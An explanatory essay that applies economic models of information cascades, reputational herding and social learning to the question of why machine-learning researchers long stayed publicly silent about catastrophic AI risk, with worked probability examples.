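# Do information cascades explain why AI researchers stayed silent about AI risk?

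## The silence in question and the cascade explanation of it

An information cascade occurs when a person's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on their own private evidence. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain how large groups settle on one behaviour, sometimes the wrong one, without being forced to. It may help explain why researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) said little in public about catastrophic risk through the 2010s and early 2020s. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and many of these researchers gave it real weight in confidential surveys. Perhaps each researcher saw that colleagues were saying little, reasonably took this as a sign that there was little to worry about, and kept quiet too.

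### The gap between public talk and private answers

Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the concern he saw machine-learning researchers express on social media and in mainstream venues was far too mild for a field in which about half of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, Bensinger (2022) wrote that researchers who grow more worried about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) seldom say so loudly to their peers. He attributed this mostly to nervousness about what is respectable to say, and much less to informed disagreement.

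Critch and Krueger (2020) noticed a similar silence in the technical literature. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested four historical reasons. The safety of the whole species is a hard objective for any single researcher to pursue. Computer science had no culture of writing about the harms its inventions might do. Most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, which authors prefer to give as their reason for doing it. And the idea of existential risk from AI first became popular as science fiction, which put some academics off.

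Not everyone accepts that there was a gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, found that most of the AI experts who answered his survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, drew the opposite conclusion from a much larger University College London survey. If most researchers were never worried, their silence needs no special explanation. Whatever its cause, the silence has ended. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September 2026 millions of people had learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the probability of extinction.

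"Silence" also covers several kinds of conduct. A researcher may never raise the subject, or may decline to comment when asked directly, perhaps on the ground that scientists do their research and leave the future to others. A researcher may also publicly dismiss the topic as irresponsible speculation. Bensinger listed versions of all of these among the field's habits. Strictly, a public dismissal is speech, and colleagues who hear it learn a good deal about the speaker's view. They learn much less from the fact that nobody has mentioned extinction, which they may not even notice. The cascade explanation concerns people who do not speak, so it works only if others can infer something from their silence.

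### The simple binary model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) opens with an example from academic publishing. A journal referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Because no referee judges quality perfectly, the earlier rejection should make this referee more inclined to reject it too. A third referee, who knows of two rejections, has still more reason to reject. As rejections accumulate, at some point a referee's own reading of the paper stops affecting the decision.

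Their basic version of the argument is now called the simple binary model. People decide one after another, in an order everyone knows, whether to adopt or reject some behaviour. Adopting is the better choice in one state of the world and rejecting is better in the other, and the two states are equally likely at the outset. Everyone gains the same amount from choosing correctly. Before choosing, each person receives a private signal, which is evidence no one else sees, and it points to the true state with probability *p* greater than one half. The signals are independent once the state is fixed. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced decides by tossing a fair coin.

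Abhijit Banerjee published a different model of the same process in the same year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the right answer in Banerjee's model is a single point between 0 and 1. Some people have no signal, and those who have one cannot tell whether it is exactly right or pure noise. Only people who choose the exact point are rewarded. People therefore do better to copy a predecessor's point, which might be right, than to pick one near it, so a crowd can settle on a wrong answer. The binary version leads to the same conclusion with much easier arithmetic.

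For silence about AI, let the state be whether catastrophic risk is serious. The action is to speak about the risk publicly or stay silent. A researcher's signal is what they have privately noticed or worked out, which is either alarming or reassuring. The payoff comes from speaking if the risk is serious and staying silent if it is not. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time.

Ann chooses first, with only her own signal to go on. She speaks if it is alarming and stays silent if it is reassuring, so her choice reveals which signal she saw. In this example, she stays silent.

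Bob chooses second and can work out that Ann's signal was reassuring. If his is reassuring too, he stays silent. If his is alarming, the two signals cancel and he is back at even odds, so he tosses the coin.

Carol chooses third. If Bob spoke, she can infer that his signal was alarming, since he would never have gone against Ann if his signal had agreed with hers. Ann's and Bob's evidence then cancels, which leaves Carol in Ann's position, free to follow her own signal. If Bob stayed silent, Carol has to weigh two silences. Bob's is weaker evidence than Ann's, because he might have had an alarming signal and stayed silent because of a coin toss.

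An observation's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the risk is real than if it is not. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the risk, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Ann's silence has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. After Ann's silence, the chance that Bob stays silent is 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65 if the risk is real and 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85 if it is not, so his silence has a ratio of about 0.76. The two silences together have a ratio of 0.43 × 0.76, about 0.33. If Carol's own signal is alarming, it has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, about 2.33, which brings the total to 0.33 × 2.33, about 0.76. That is still below 1, so she stays silent despite her signal.

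| Chooser | What they have seen | Own signal | Resulting belief that the risk is serious | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | nothing | alarming | 70% | speak |
| Ann | nothing | reassuring | 30% | stay silent |
| Bob | Ann silent | alarming | 50% | toss a coin |
| Bob | Ann silent | reassuring | 16% | stay silent |
| Carol | Ann and Bob silent | alarming | 43% | stay silent |
| Carol | Ann and Bob silent | reassuring | 12% | stay silent |

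Carol is in an information cascade. Because the copied choice is not speaking, it is a cascade on silence.

Dan comes fourth and sees three silences, but the third gives him no information. Carol would have been silent whatever she had seen, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Dan is therefore in the same position as Carol, with two informative silences against one signal of his own, and he stays silent for the same reason. Everyone after him does the same, so the hundredth researcher sees ninety-nine silences that together provide only as much evidence as Ann's and Bob's.

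A lead of two is therefore enough to start a cascade. When earlier choices are evenly split, the next person follows their own signal. When one side leads by one, a person whose signal agrees with that side chooses it, and a person whose signal disagrees tosses a coin. Once one side leads by two, no single signal can outweigh the lead, so everyone who follows chooses the leading side. The lead keeps growing, but the later choices add no information.

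When each person's signal is right 70% of the time, there is a 59.5% chance that a correct cascade has begun after two people have chosen and a 19.5% chance that a wrong one has. In the remaining 21% of cases, the first two have chosen differently, and the third and fourth start again from scratch. Over all rounds, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or 24.7%. Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the general formula for the chance of a correct cascade in 1992. It is *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], which gives 75.3% here. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 0.04%.

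A researcher who relied only on their own signal would be wrong 30% of the time. Watching the choices of an unlimited number of colleagues lowers that only to about 25%. If researchers could also see one another's signals, the error would shrink towards zero as evidence accumulated. Researchers collectively have that evidence, but from the third or fifth person on, their choices no longer reveal their signals to anyone else.

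The order in which evidence arrives therefore matters a great deal. Suppose two of four researchers have alarming signals and two have reassuring ones. All four speak if the alarmed pair choose first, and all four stay silent if the reassured pair do. A prominent first mover has even more influence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that if the first person's signal is known to be even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second person no longer faces a tie and defers, as does everyone after. In a field that looks to a few eminent figures, the silence of one could then be enough to keep everyone else silent, and the whole field's behaviour would rest on one person's evidence.

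The arithmetic does not depend on researchers starting at even odds of catastrophe or waiting until the probability passes one half to speak, both of which may look absurd. In the 1992 model, a person adopts when the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which need not be one half. Suppose researchers start out thinking the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and also think a public warning becomes right at 10%. The likelihood ratios stay the same. After two silences, a researcher with an alarming signal puts the chance at about 8%, and one with a reassuring signal puts it below 2%, so both stay silent. If the risk is real, the chance of a cascade on silence is still 24.7%.

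The cascade explanation does depend, though, on researchers starting close to the threshold for speaking out. A researcher who begins at 3% and receives an alarming signal reaches only about 7%, and stays silent without looking at what anyone else does. A field of such researchers would be just as quiet as one in a cascade, but without any copying, because its members would not be very worried.

### The argument and its four premises

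Set out as an argument, the cascade explanation of the silence has four premises:

1. Researchers choose once, one after another, whether to speak publicly about catastrophic risk.
2. Each sees every earlier choice, silence included, but not the evidence behind it.
3. Each holds one private signal of limited strength, independent of everyone else's once the truth is fixed.
4. Each cares only about being right: about speaking if the risk warrants it and staying silent if it does not.

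Eventually, therefore, one choice will lead the other by two, and from then on every researcher will make that choice regardless of their own signal. If the early researchers happened to stay silent, the rest will too, including those whose own evidence was alarming.

The premises guarantee a cascade, but they are equally consistent with a cascade of people speaking out. To get silence, the argument must also assume that the first few researchers either had reassuring signals or were undecided and chose silence by a coin toss. This doesn't count much against the model, which is meant to show that early accidents have lasting effects. But it means the argument explains why a silence would last and spread better than it explains why the silence began.

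The explanation depends on each premise. Because the order is fixed, Bob knows that Ann had nobody to copy, so he can infer her signal from her choice. If researchers could not see one another's silence, they could not know that silent colleagues had built up a lead over those who spoke. If they could see the evidence behind each choice, that lead would soon stop mattering. The signals must also be bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how strongly any one of them can point either way. Without that limit, Carol might not follow the others, because a researcher with proof of danger, or something close to it, would speak however many others had stayed silent. Finally, because the signals are independent, Bob's evidence adds to Ann's. If the two had merely read the same reassuring article, his silence would add little to hers.

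The fourth premise distinguishes the cascade explanation from more familiar accounts of conformity. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues listed the main mechanisms that others had proposed for uniform behaviour: punishment of deviants, gains that grow as more people do the same thing, a preference for conformity, and communication of the reasons for one choice over another. Their model leaves out all four. The researchers in the queue copy because, on the evidence they have, it is the best way to get the answer right. They don't fear a colleague's disapproval or the loss of a grant for speaking, and they don't value conformity for its own sake.

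So the silent people in a cascade are sincere. Carol's signal alone would have put her at 70%, but her colleagues' silence has lowered her private belief, which is what she thinks after combining her signal with what she infers from others, to 43%. Because the model's stakes are even, silence is then her correct choice. She would also answer 43% in a confidential survey, since it would measure her private belief and not her signal.

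That limits what a cascade could explain about the gap Bensinger described. It can account for a field whose members together hold far more alarming evidence than they express in public. It can also account for survey answers that startle an outsider, if researchers require a high probability before they speak, as Carol does when she keeps quiet at 43%. But it cannot explain why a researcher who believes the risk is large enough to warrant a public warning would say nothing.

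Suppose that the four premises hold and a thousand researchers have said nothing. A cascade on silence is about three times as likely if there is no serious risk (75.3%) as if there is (24.7%), so the silence is some reassurance. But it is no more reassuring than Ann and Bob's silence was to Carol, because the other 998 researchers' silence adds no evidence.

### Reputational herding

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), published two years before the cascade papers, described a less innocent reason to disregard one's own evidence. Managers can imitate other managers' investments, despite what they privately know, because they care about their standing in the labour market. Reputational herding means copying earlier choices to look competent, regardless of one's own evidence.

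Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) summarise the model in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with informative signals, or dumb, with signals that are noise, and neither knows which they are. Employers observe each manager's decision and how the investment turns out, then revise their opinion of the manager's ability. The managers care only about that opinion. Suppose the first manager invests and the second privately receives a bad signal. Scharfstein and Stein thought the second would follow the first only if smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because then disagreeing makes both managers look more likely to be dumb.

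Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding doesn't require such a link. A manager looks smart when events bear out the decision, so the second manager wants to back the more likely outcome, and the first manager's decision has already affected which outcome seems more likely. They found that this kind of herding is certain to begin in a long enough line of managers with independent signals.

This account becomes a second explanation of silence about AI if researchers take the place of managers, and peers and hiring committees take the place of the labour market. It still assumes that people choose in sequence and can see earlier choices. It drops the fourth premise, because these researchers want to look right, and that can lead them to act differently than if they wanted to be right. For example, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks that even 10% would justify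 a warning will speak under the fourth premise. If the same researcher wants to have backed the winning side, they will keep quiet, because by their own estimate there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen and silence will look right. Reputational herding can therefore lead someone to withhold a warning they privately think is justified, which an information cascade cannot do.

Public behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish the two kinds of herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that either kind can occur without the other, but that both lead to the same choices in the simplest case, where signals are independent and two-valued and payoffs are suitably matched. Even a perfect record of which researchers spoke, and when, might fit both equally well.

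The reputational model fits AI risk imperfectly in one respect. An investment eventually makes or loses money, and the prospect of that result is a manager's only reason to trust a private signal. Nobody could expect a result soon on catastrophic AI risk, and after a catastrophe there would be no hiring committees to reward whoever had predicted it. Until a result comes in, peers can judge a researcher only against what they already believe. Alarmed and reassured researchers therefore have the same incentive to sound like someone their peers already consider sensible. The pressure to express the expected view is, if anything, stronger than it is for managers, but it comes less from watching a sequence of earlier choices and more from knowing what the audience thinks.

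Nobody appears to have published a full application of either model to AI researchers' silence. Bensinger attributed the silence to researchers' fear of sounding strange and of seeming to attack their own field, and none of Critch and Krueger's four reasons involves researchers drawing conclusions from one another's choices. The closest published work, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), used information cascades to help explain the spread of alarm rather than silence. It discussed the public reaction in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic drew over 100 million views, far more than similar warnings from better-known people had drawn. The four-premise argument is therefore a reconstruction that applies the 1992 model to AI risk, and none of these writers has defended it.

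## Researchers do not choose once and in order

In the binary model, people choose in a fixed order, and each person sees all the earlier choices. This is how Carol could work out how strong the evidence from two silences was. Each person also chooses only once, at a set time, so nobody can wait to see what others do or later correct the impression their choice left.

Unlike people in the basic cascade model, researchers can choose more than once and in any order. Someone who says nothing at this year's conference can speak at the next one, fall quiet again, or return with the opposite view. Dozens of people may make up their minds in the same week after reading the same result. Researchers also give reasons for their conclusions. Vives (2009), in the textbook chapter *Learning from others and herding*, objected that the basic model holds people to a "rigid sequential procedure" and doubted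 that it fits any of its usual applications well, from the choice of a shop to medicine and religion. Economists have since relaxed the procedure in several ways, and not all of the results count against the cascade explanation.

### Choosing when to speak

Because a researcher can speak up later but can hardly take back a public warning, staying silent has some value if colleagues may soon reveal what they know. Chamley and Gale (1994) studied this situation among investors in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. Lecture notes from Ohio State illustrate it with firms in a recession. Some firms notice a risky but promising project, and noticing one is itself a sign that the economy is recovering. Each firm would like to see whether others invest before it commits its own money, but if they all wait, none learns anything.

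In this version of the example, nobody tells Ann and Bob who goes first. Each may speak at either of two dates or not at all. Signals are still right 70% of the time, and the two states are still equally likely at the outset. A justified warning is worth 0.4, a false alarm is worth −0.6 and silence is worth 0, so speaking is worthwhile only if the chance that the risk is serious is above 60%. (If the threshold were 50%, a colleague's silence could at worst bring an alarmed researcher back to even odds, so waiting would never prevent a mistake.) Waiting until the second date takes 10% off the value of speaking.

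Suppose Ann's signal is alarming. She is then 70% confident that the risk is real, and speaking now is worth 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10. If Bob speaks at once whenever he is alarmed, Ann gains by waiting. There is a 58% chance that he speaks, which would raise her confidence to 84%, and a 42% chance that he stays silent, which would lower it to 50% and stop her from speaking. Waiting is therefore worth 0.142, before subtracting the loss from delay. If Bob also waits, Ann learns nothing from the first date and speaks later, when speaking is worth less.

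| What Bob does if alarmed | Ann speaks now | Ann waits |
|---|---|---|
| speaks now | 0.100 | 0.128 |
| waits | 0.100 | 0.090 |

It is therefore not stable for both to speak now, because each would rather wait and watch the other. Both waiting is not stable either, since each would rather speak now than say the same thing later. This holds for any penalty for delay above zero and below about 30%. Above that, both speak immediately.

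In the only equilibrium where Ann and Bob use the same strategy, each speaks at once with 78% probability if alarmed and otherwise waits. When both are alarmed, there is about a 5% chance that both wait. Ann then sees that Bob is silent but can't tell whether he is reassured or is waiting as she is. Her estimate falls to 58%, just short of the threshold, so she stays silent at the second date, and Bob does the same. More dates would not help, because neither would learn anything new.

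This kind of collapse is much more likely in a large field. The Ohio State notes show that as a group grows, each person's chance of moving first shrinks towards zero, but the chances that nobody, one person or two people move first each approach a fixed value. If the example is extended to a very large field and the risk is real, there is a 39% chance that nobody speaks at the first date or any later one, even though 70% of the field hold alarming signals. If the risk is not real, the chance is 67%. The whole field's silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.58, which makes it weaker evidence against the risk than Ann's silence alone was in the queue.

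Gale and Chamley (1992), in a working-paper version of the same article, find that, in the limit, a period of low activity is followed by either a surge or a collapse. Adding more people only increases the number who delay. The surge comes because, once a noticeable share of the group has acted, everyone else can infer nearly the whole truth from that share. When people are also very patient, they wait until they are almost sure, so hardly anyone acts wrongly, but the group can still fail to act when it should.

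This bias towards inaction matters because it gives a reason to expect silence in particular. When people choose once and in a fixed order, there is no such bias, and silence results only from accidents early in the order. But the bias depends on the model's assumptions. In Chamley and Gale's model, only people who have found an opportunity can act. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a later result by Chamley in which everyone can act and each person has a direct signal about the state, and the bias disappears. That version has several possible outcomes, including one in which most people rush to act and only the most pessimistic delay. Researchers fall somewhere between the two cases, because a researcher must be worried to announce a worry, but one who starts out reassured can be won over and join in later.

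With only two possible signals, the model also can't show who would go first. Vives describes a two-person version by Gale in which signals vary in strength from −1 to 1, and acting is worthwhile if the two signals add up to more than zero. Each person acts at once if their signal exceeds a cut-off, which is about 0.30 when delay reduces the gain from acting by 10%. The most alarmed therefore speak first, and nobody has to choose at random. Two people who each have a signal of 0.2 will both wait, see nothing happen and never act, although their joint evidence favours acting. Vives also describes a model by Zhang in which people differ in how reliable their signals are. After a pause, the best-informed person acts, and all the others follow immediately, whatever their own evidence.

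Waiting, unlike an information cascade, can silence a researcher who thinks a warning is justified. Ann, at 70%, is such a researcher. She says nothing because she hopes to learn more from Bob, not because she wants to leave the burden of speaking to him. But Gale and Chamley found that when people can respond to one another quickly, the game ends very quickly. Researchers can respond within weeks, so mutual waiting could hardly explain a decade of silence. A collapse could last that long, but it would leave the silent researchers below their own threshold for warning, as Carol was.

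### Speaking again and changing one's mind

A collapse lasts forever in these models because nobody receives any further evidence, whereas AI researchers keep receiving it. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) examines a group whose members each get a new private signal in every period, choose an action, and then see what everyone else chose. Anyone can switch actions in any period without penalty. Each person picks whatever looks best in the current period and never acts just to get others to reveal what they know. For AI researchers, a period might be a month in which each of them learns something, decides whether to voice concern, and sees what the others did.

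For a person working alone, the chance of choosing wrongly after *t* periods shrinks roughly as e^(−*rt*), where *r* measures how informative their private signals are. If *n* people shared all their signals, it would shrink as e^(−*nrt*). Harel and colleagues proved that when people see only one another's actions, the rate has a limit that does not depend on *n*, which is 4*r* for signals that follow a bell curve. A thousand researchers who shared their evidence would learn a thousand times as fast as one working alone. If they saw only one another's actions, they would learn at most four times as fast. In the long run, those actions would transmit at most 0.4% of their private evidence, and the group would do worse than four researchers who shared theirs.

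An early consensus, which can form by chance, slows them down. To break with it, a person needs private evidence strong enough to outweigh the apparent agreement of everyone else, and the longer everyone agrees, the stronger that evidence must be. Meanwhile, people keep gathering private evidence. Harel and colleagues showed that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, then almost certainly every member's own signals, taken alone, point strongly to the right answer. In a queue, by contrast, some of the people who follow a wrong cascade have misleading signals of their own.

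A field in this state would look much like the one Bensinger thought he saw. Every researcher would have alarming evidence of their own, and none would speak. Like Carol, though, they would be sincere, so a confidential survey would record what they had concluded from everyone's silence, not their own evidence.

The result about rates concerns the very long run, so Harel and colleagues also looked at the early periods. They kept the group's total evidence per period constant while dividing it among more and more people. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will follow the first period's majority in the second period and for any given number of periods after that. In their example, that first majority is right at most 84% of the time. A group can therefore settle on a wrong choice even when its members all choose at the same time, as it can when they choose one after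 another.

In this model, a wrong consensus always breaks eventually, because someone gathers enough evidence to reject it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a related model by Caplin and Leahy, in which firms keep receiving private information about their projects. After an uneventful period, many firms quit at about the same time, and by then they know enough for quitting to be the right decision.

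Later work has removed some of the restrictions. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) extended the ceiling to people who see only their neighbours and who think ahead. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) explains that thinking ahead complicates matters because a person may do something that looks wrong today to get others to reveal what they know tomorrow. For example, a researcher might voice more alarm at a workshop than they feel, to find out who agrees.

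Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, present a more hopeful result. In their model, each person gets one signal at the start, then acts repeatedly while watching neighbours who watch them back. If signals vary finely enough to rule out exact ties, everyone settles on the same action, and the chance that it is the right one approaches certainty as the group grows, whatever the shape of the network. This is compatible with the ceiling on speed because it concerns where a group ends up, not how long it takes. For the silence of AI researchers, the delay may be all that matters, because a field could stay silent for thirty years before correcting itself.

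### Not knowing one's place in the line

Even researchers who did choose one after another would seldom know the order. Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many have declined or where they themselves are in the line. No cascade on declining can start under those conditions. If seeing no adopters were enough to make people decline whatever their own evidence, the first person would decline too, and so would everyone after. The lack of adopters would then reveal nothing about anyone's evidence, so nobody would have a reason to ignore their own. Vives notes that the same economists tested the model in the laboratory and found support for it. If speaking out is the visible act, the model allows a cascade of researchers speaking out but not one of researchers staying silent.

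The result holds only if people know nothing about their position in the sequence, and researchers know something about theirs. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Herrera and Hörner showing that a rough idea of one's position is enough to bring back cascades of both kinds. Someone who knows they come late and sees few adopters infers that many earlier people chose not to adopt. Similarly, someone who joins a field of thousands and hears nobody mention a subject can infer that many of them chose not to raise it.

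People can also end up copying each other without seeing everyone's choices. Suppose each person sees the choice of just one randomly selected predecessor. Once that choice becomes more informative than a private signal, each newcomer copies it, and evidence stops accumulating. Seeing what a few random colleagues do could therefore sustain a silence about as well as seeing what everyone has done.

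Other gaps in what people see can give them reason to trust dissenters. Vives describes a model by Callander and Hörner in which tourists and better-informed locals choose between restaurants, and a newcomer sees how many people sit in each but not when they arrived. If tourists are common enough and locals know enough more than they do, a lone diner is more likely to be right than the crowd, because whoever went against the crowd is most likely a local. A researcher who reasoned this way would pay more attention to the few who warned than to the many who said nothing. People who decide without seeing anyone else's choice also help others learn the right answer, because their choices add independent evidence. Suppose the *n*th person in line has a 1-in-*n* chance of seeing nobody and otherwise sees everyone ahead. People who see nobody become ever rarer, but the others still get the answer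 right eventually.

This reasoning assumes that researchers allow for copying. Someone who forgot about it would treat each silence as a separate judgement. After ten silences, a researcher with an alarming signal should put the probability of danger at 43%, as Carol did. Counting all ten as independent would lower it to about 1 in 2,000. If researchers made this mistake, their silence would be very hard to break, but they would also be privately confident that there was no danger. That does not fit the survey answers that Bensinger cited.

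### Giving reasons

Conversation is a more serious problem for the cascade explanation, because no cascade forms among people who share all their evidence. Researchers need not even describe all of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe results going back to the 1980s in which two people who repeatedly tell each other their probabilities end up with the same probability. A researcher who says "I'd put it at 20%" reveals far more than one who only speaks out or stays silent, because the stated probability changes whenever their evidence does, whereas they would stay silent at any probability below their threshold for speaking.

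A little conversation is not enough to prevent wrong cascades, however. In a version of the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person learns the private signal of the person immediately ahead, and these cascades still form and can last forever. Hearing one colleague's reasons is much like having a slightly better signal of one's own, and the others' accumulated actions soon outweigh that too. The reasons have to reach more people than the next in line. A published argument does, and in the binary model it need not be strong. If everyone in Carol's position learned of one more alarming signal as good as her own, those with alarming signals would raise their estimate from 43% to 64% and start to speak.

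A defender of the cascade explanation must therefore hold that AI researchers rarely told each other why they were worried or calm, and Bensinger's account suggests that they did not do so nearly enough. But if the nervousness he blamed kept them from sharing their evidence, the cascade could operate only because of that nervousness. Researchers write papers and argue for a living, so a large part of what needs explaining would be why they saw each other's choices but not the reasons behind them.

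### Cohorts as a rough queue

The best defense of the original argument is that academic fields do have a loose order. Doctoral students arrive after their supervisors have settled into a way of talking about the subject, and they watch senior researchers more closely than senior researchers watch them. On this view, a cascade depends on influence running mostly in one direction.

The theory supports the reply. Bikhchandani and colleagues modify the binary model so that Ann chooses, then Ann and Bob, then Ann, Bob and Carol, and so on, with each person seeing only those ahead of them. Everyone chooses repeatedly, but the cascades survive because Ann learns nothing from the others and so never changes her mind. Similar failures occur in networks with what economists call a royal family, a small group whom everybody watches but who do not watch everybody back. If its members start with misleading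 signals, the whole population can end up wrong, even though people act repeatedly and think ahead.

A queue can also form without anyone imposing it. In the two-date example, Ann and Bob have another stable arrangement besides the random one. Bob speaks at once if he is alarmed, Ann always waits to see what he does, and neither gains by deviating. *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang 2011) analyses similar asymmetric arrangements among many players, in which a subgroup decides in some periods while the others wait whatever their signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when the players are patient enough, each subgroup shrinks to one person and play comes to resemble the binary model. Seniority is an obvious way for a field to settle who goes first.

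The problem with the cohort reply is that the majority of a cohort is less likely to be wrong than one person. If the founding cohort has 25 members who choose simultaneously, each on a signal that is right 70% of the time, the chance that most of them choose wrongly is under 2%, compared with a 24.7% chance of a wrong cascade in the queue. Later cohorts might copy that majority without thinking, but they would very probably be copying a correct choice.

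A cascade could still have led the field to the wrong view in two ways. The 25 founding signals may have been very weak, which is plausible for a danger that no one had yet observed. If each is right only 55% of the time, the chance that most of them are wrong rises to 31%. Or newcomers may have looked to only two or three eminent people, as in the royal family case. Both are possible, but they require assumptions about how this particular field worked that the fixed-order model did not need.

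Dropping the assumption that researchers choose once and in order weakens the cascade explanation but does not refute it. In nearly all of these models, people who see what others do but not why learn slowly, so a field could plausibly stay quiet for years on little evidence. But two early silences could not keep everyone after them silent for good unless people watched a few others who did not watch them back, or new evidence stopped arriving. Even the weaker explanation calls for caution, because Mossel and Tamuz regard models of this kind as allegories at most, with very limited implications for real life.

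## Silence is rarely seen as a choice

Carol could learn from Ann's and Bob's silence only because she knew that each of them had considered the question and decided to say nothing. The binary model assumes she knew this. In a real research field, someone who has considered the risk of catastrophe and kept quiet looks the same from outside as someone who has never thought about it, because both publish papers on other subjects.

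### What a quiet colleague might be thinking

A researcher may never mention catastrophic risk because they haven't considered it, because they considered it and found little to worry about, because they are worried but unwilling to say so, or because a contract with their employer forbids them to speak. The cascade explanation works only if onlookers think the second reason is the most likely, since silence for any of the other reasons isn't evidence against the risk.

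The first possibility is probably common. In Field's survey of AI experts, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The survey also found that 58% did not know the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. People can worry about AI without knowing either term, so these figures don't show how many experts had never thought about catastrophe. But they suggest that many had not met the main arguments, and the silence of those experts is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good.

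To account for this in the binary model, let *k* be the probability that a researcher with alarming evidence would speak, which requires that they have considered the question and are free and willing to talk about it. If signals are right 70% of the time, a researcher stays silent with probability 1 − 0.7*k* if the risk is real and 1 − 0.3*k* if it is not. When *k* is 1, the likelihood ratio of a silence is 0.43, as it was for Ann's. If 63% of researchers have never considered the question and the rest speak whenever they are alarmed, *k* is 0.37 and the ratio rises to 0.83. If only half of those who have considered it speak when alarmed, the ratio rises to 0.92, and each silence provides almost no evidence about the risk.

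Even if each silence is weak evidence, enough of them can outweigh a researcher's own signal. With a ratio of 0.83, an alarmed researcher at the front of the queue needs to see five silences in a row, rather than two, before this happens. With a ratio of 0.92, it takes eleven. If the risk is real, the chance that the first five people all stay silent is about 22%, close to the 19.5% chance that Ann and Bob both do. So ambiguity alone delays a cascade on silence without making it much less likely. But this assumes that onlookers know *k* and can count the people who have stayed silent, and they can rarely do either.

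Silence can be hard to interpret even when a whole room witnesses it. At an AI conference in the mid-2010s, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two panellists kept quiet and let the others take the microphone. An audience member, who later described the session, then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Nobody answered at first, then two people made tentative suggestions.

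The two quiet panellists may have agreed with the rest and had nothing to add, or they may have disagreed but not wanted to say so in front of eminent colleagues. If anything, their silence was a sign of doubt, because agreement was easier to express on that stage. Carol, by contrast, takes silence as reassurance because she assumes that an alarmed person would have spoken. The pause after the question is also ambiguous. The questioner thought that the panellists were trying for the first time to work out what they could predict, but they may just have been reluctant to make a forecast that could embarrass them. The discussion was about when AGI would arrive, so neither silence is much evidence of whether anyone on the panel thought it dangerous.

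### When only speaking is visible

In the original 1992 example, the journal referee knows that another journal has already rejected the paper. Herrera and Hörner point out in *Biased Social Learning* (2012) that referees usually don't know this and can only guess where else a paper has been submitted, because journals make only their acceptances public.

Guarino, Harmgart and Huck's *Aggregate information cascades* (2011) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which people see only how many others have acted and don't know their own place in the order. Its theorem rules out a cascade on silence in this setting. Such a cascade would silence every researcher, including the first, so seeing no speakers would reveal nothing about the risk. An alarmed researcher would therefore still be 70% confident that the risk was real and should speak, so the cascade could not exist.

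The result also applies to researchers who have seen others speak. Seeing more speakers is never weaker evidence of risk than seeing fewer, so an alarmed researcher who would speak after seeing none would also speak after seeing any number.

The theorem leaves open how strong the case for speaking is. In 2024, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, worked this out for groups of different sizes. Suppose that everyone who sees no speakers follows their own signal. The person in position *i* then sees no speakers only if all *i* − 1 people ahead had reassuring signals. The chance of that is 0.3^(*i*−1) if the risk is real and 0.7^(*i*−1) if it is not. Nobody knows their position, so each person averages over all *n* places in the order:

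- If the risk is real, the chance of seeing no speakers is (1 − 0.3^*n*)/(0.7*n*).
- If it is not, the chance is (1 − 0.7^*n*)/(0.3*n*).

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of seeing no speakers. Multiplying that by 0.7/0.3, the ratio for the researcher's own alarming signal, leaves

(1 − 0.3^*n*)/(1 − 0.7^*n*).

This is always above 1, because 0.3^*n* is smaller than 0.7^*n*, so an alarmed researcher should always speak. But the ratio falls quickly towards 1 as the group grows, from 1.481 in a group of 3 to 1.029 in a group of 10 and 1.001 in a group of 19. If the two states start out equally likely, an alarmed researcher who sees no speakers should put the chance that the risk is real at about 60% in a group of 3 and barely above 50% in a group of 19. The absence of speakers never counts for more than one reassuring signal, however big the group.

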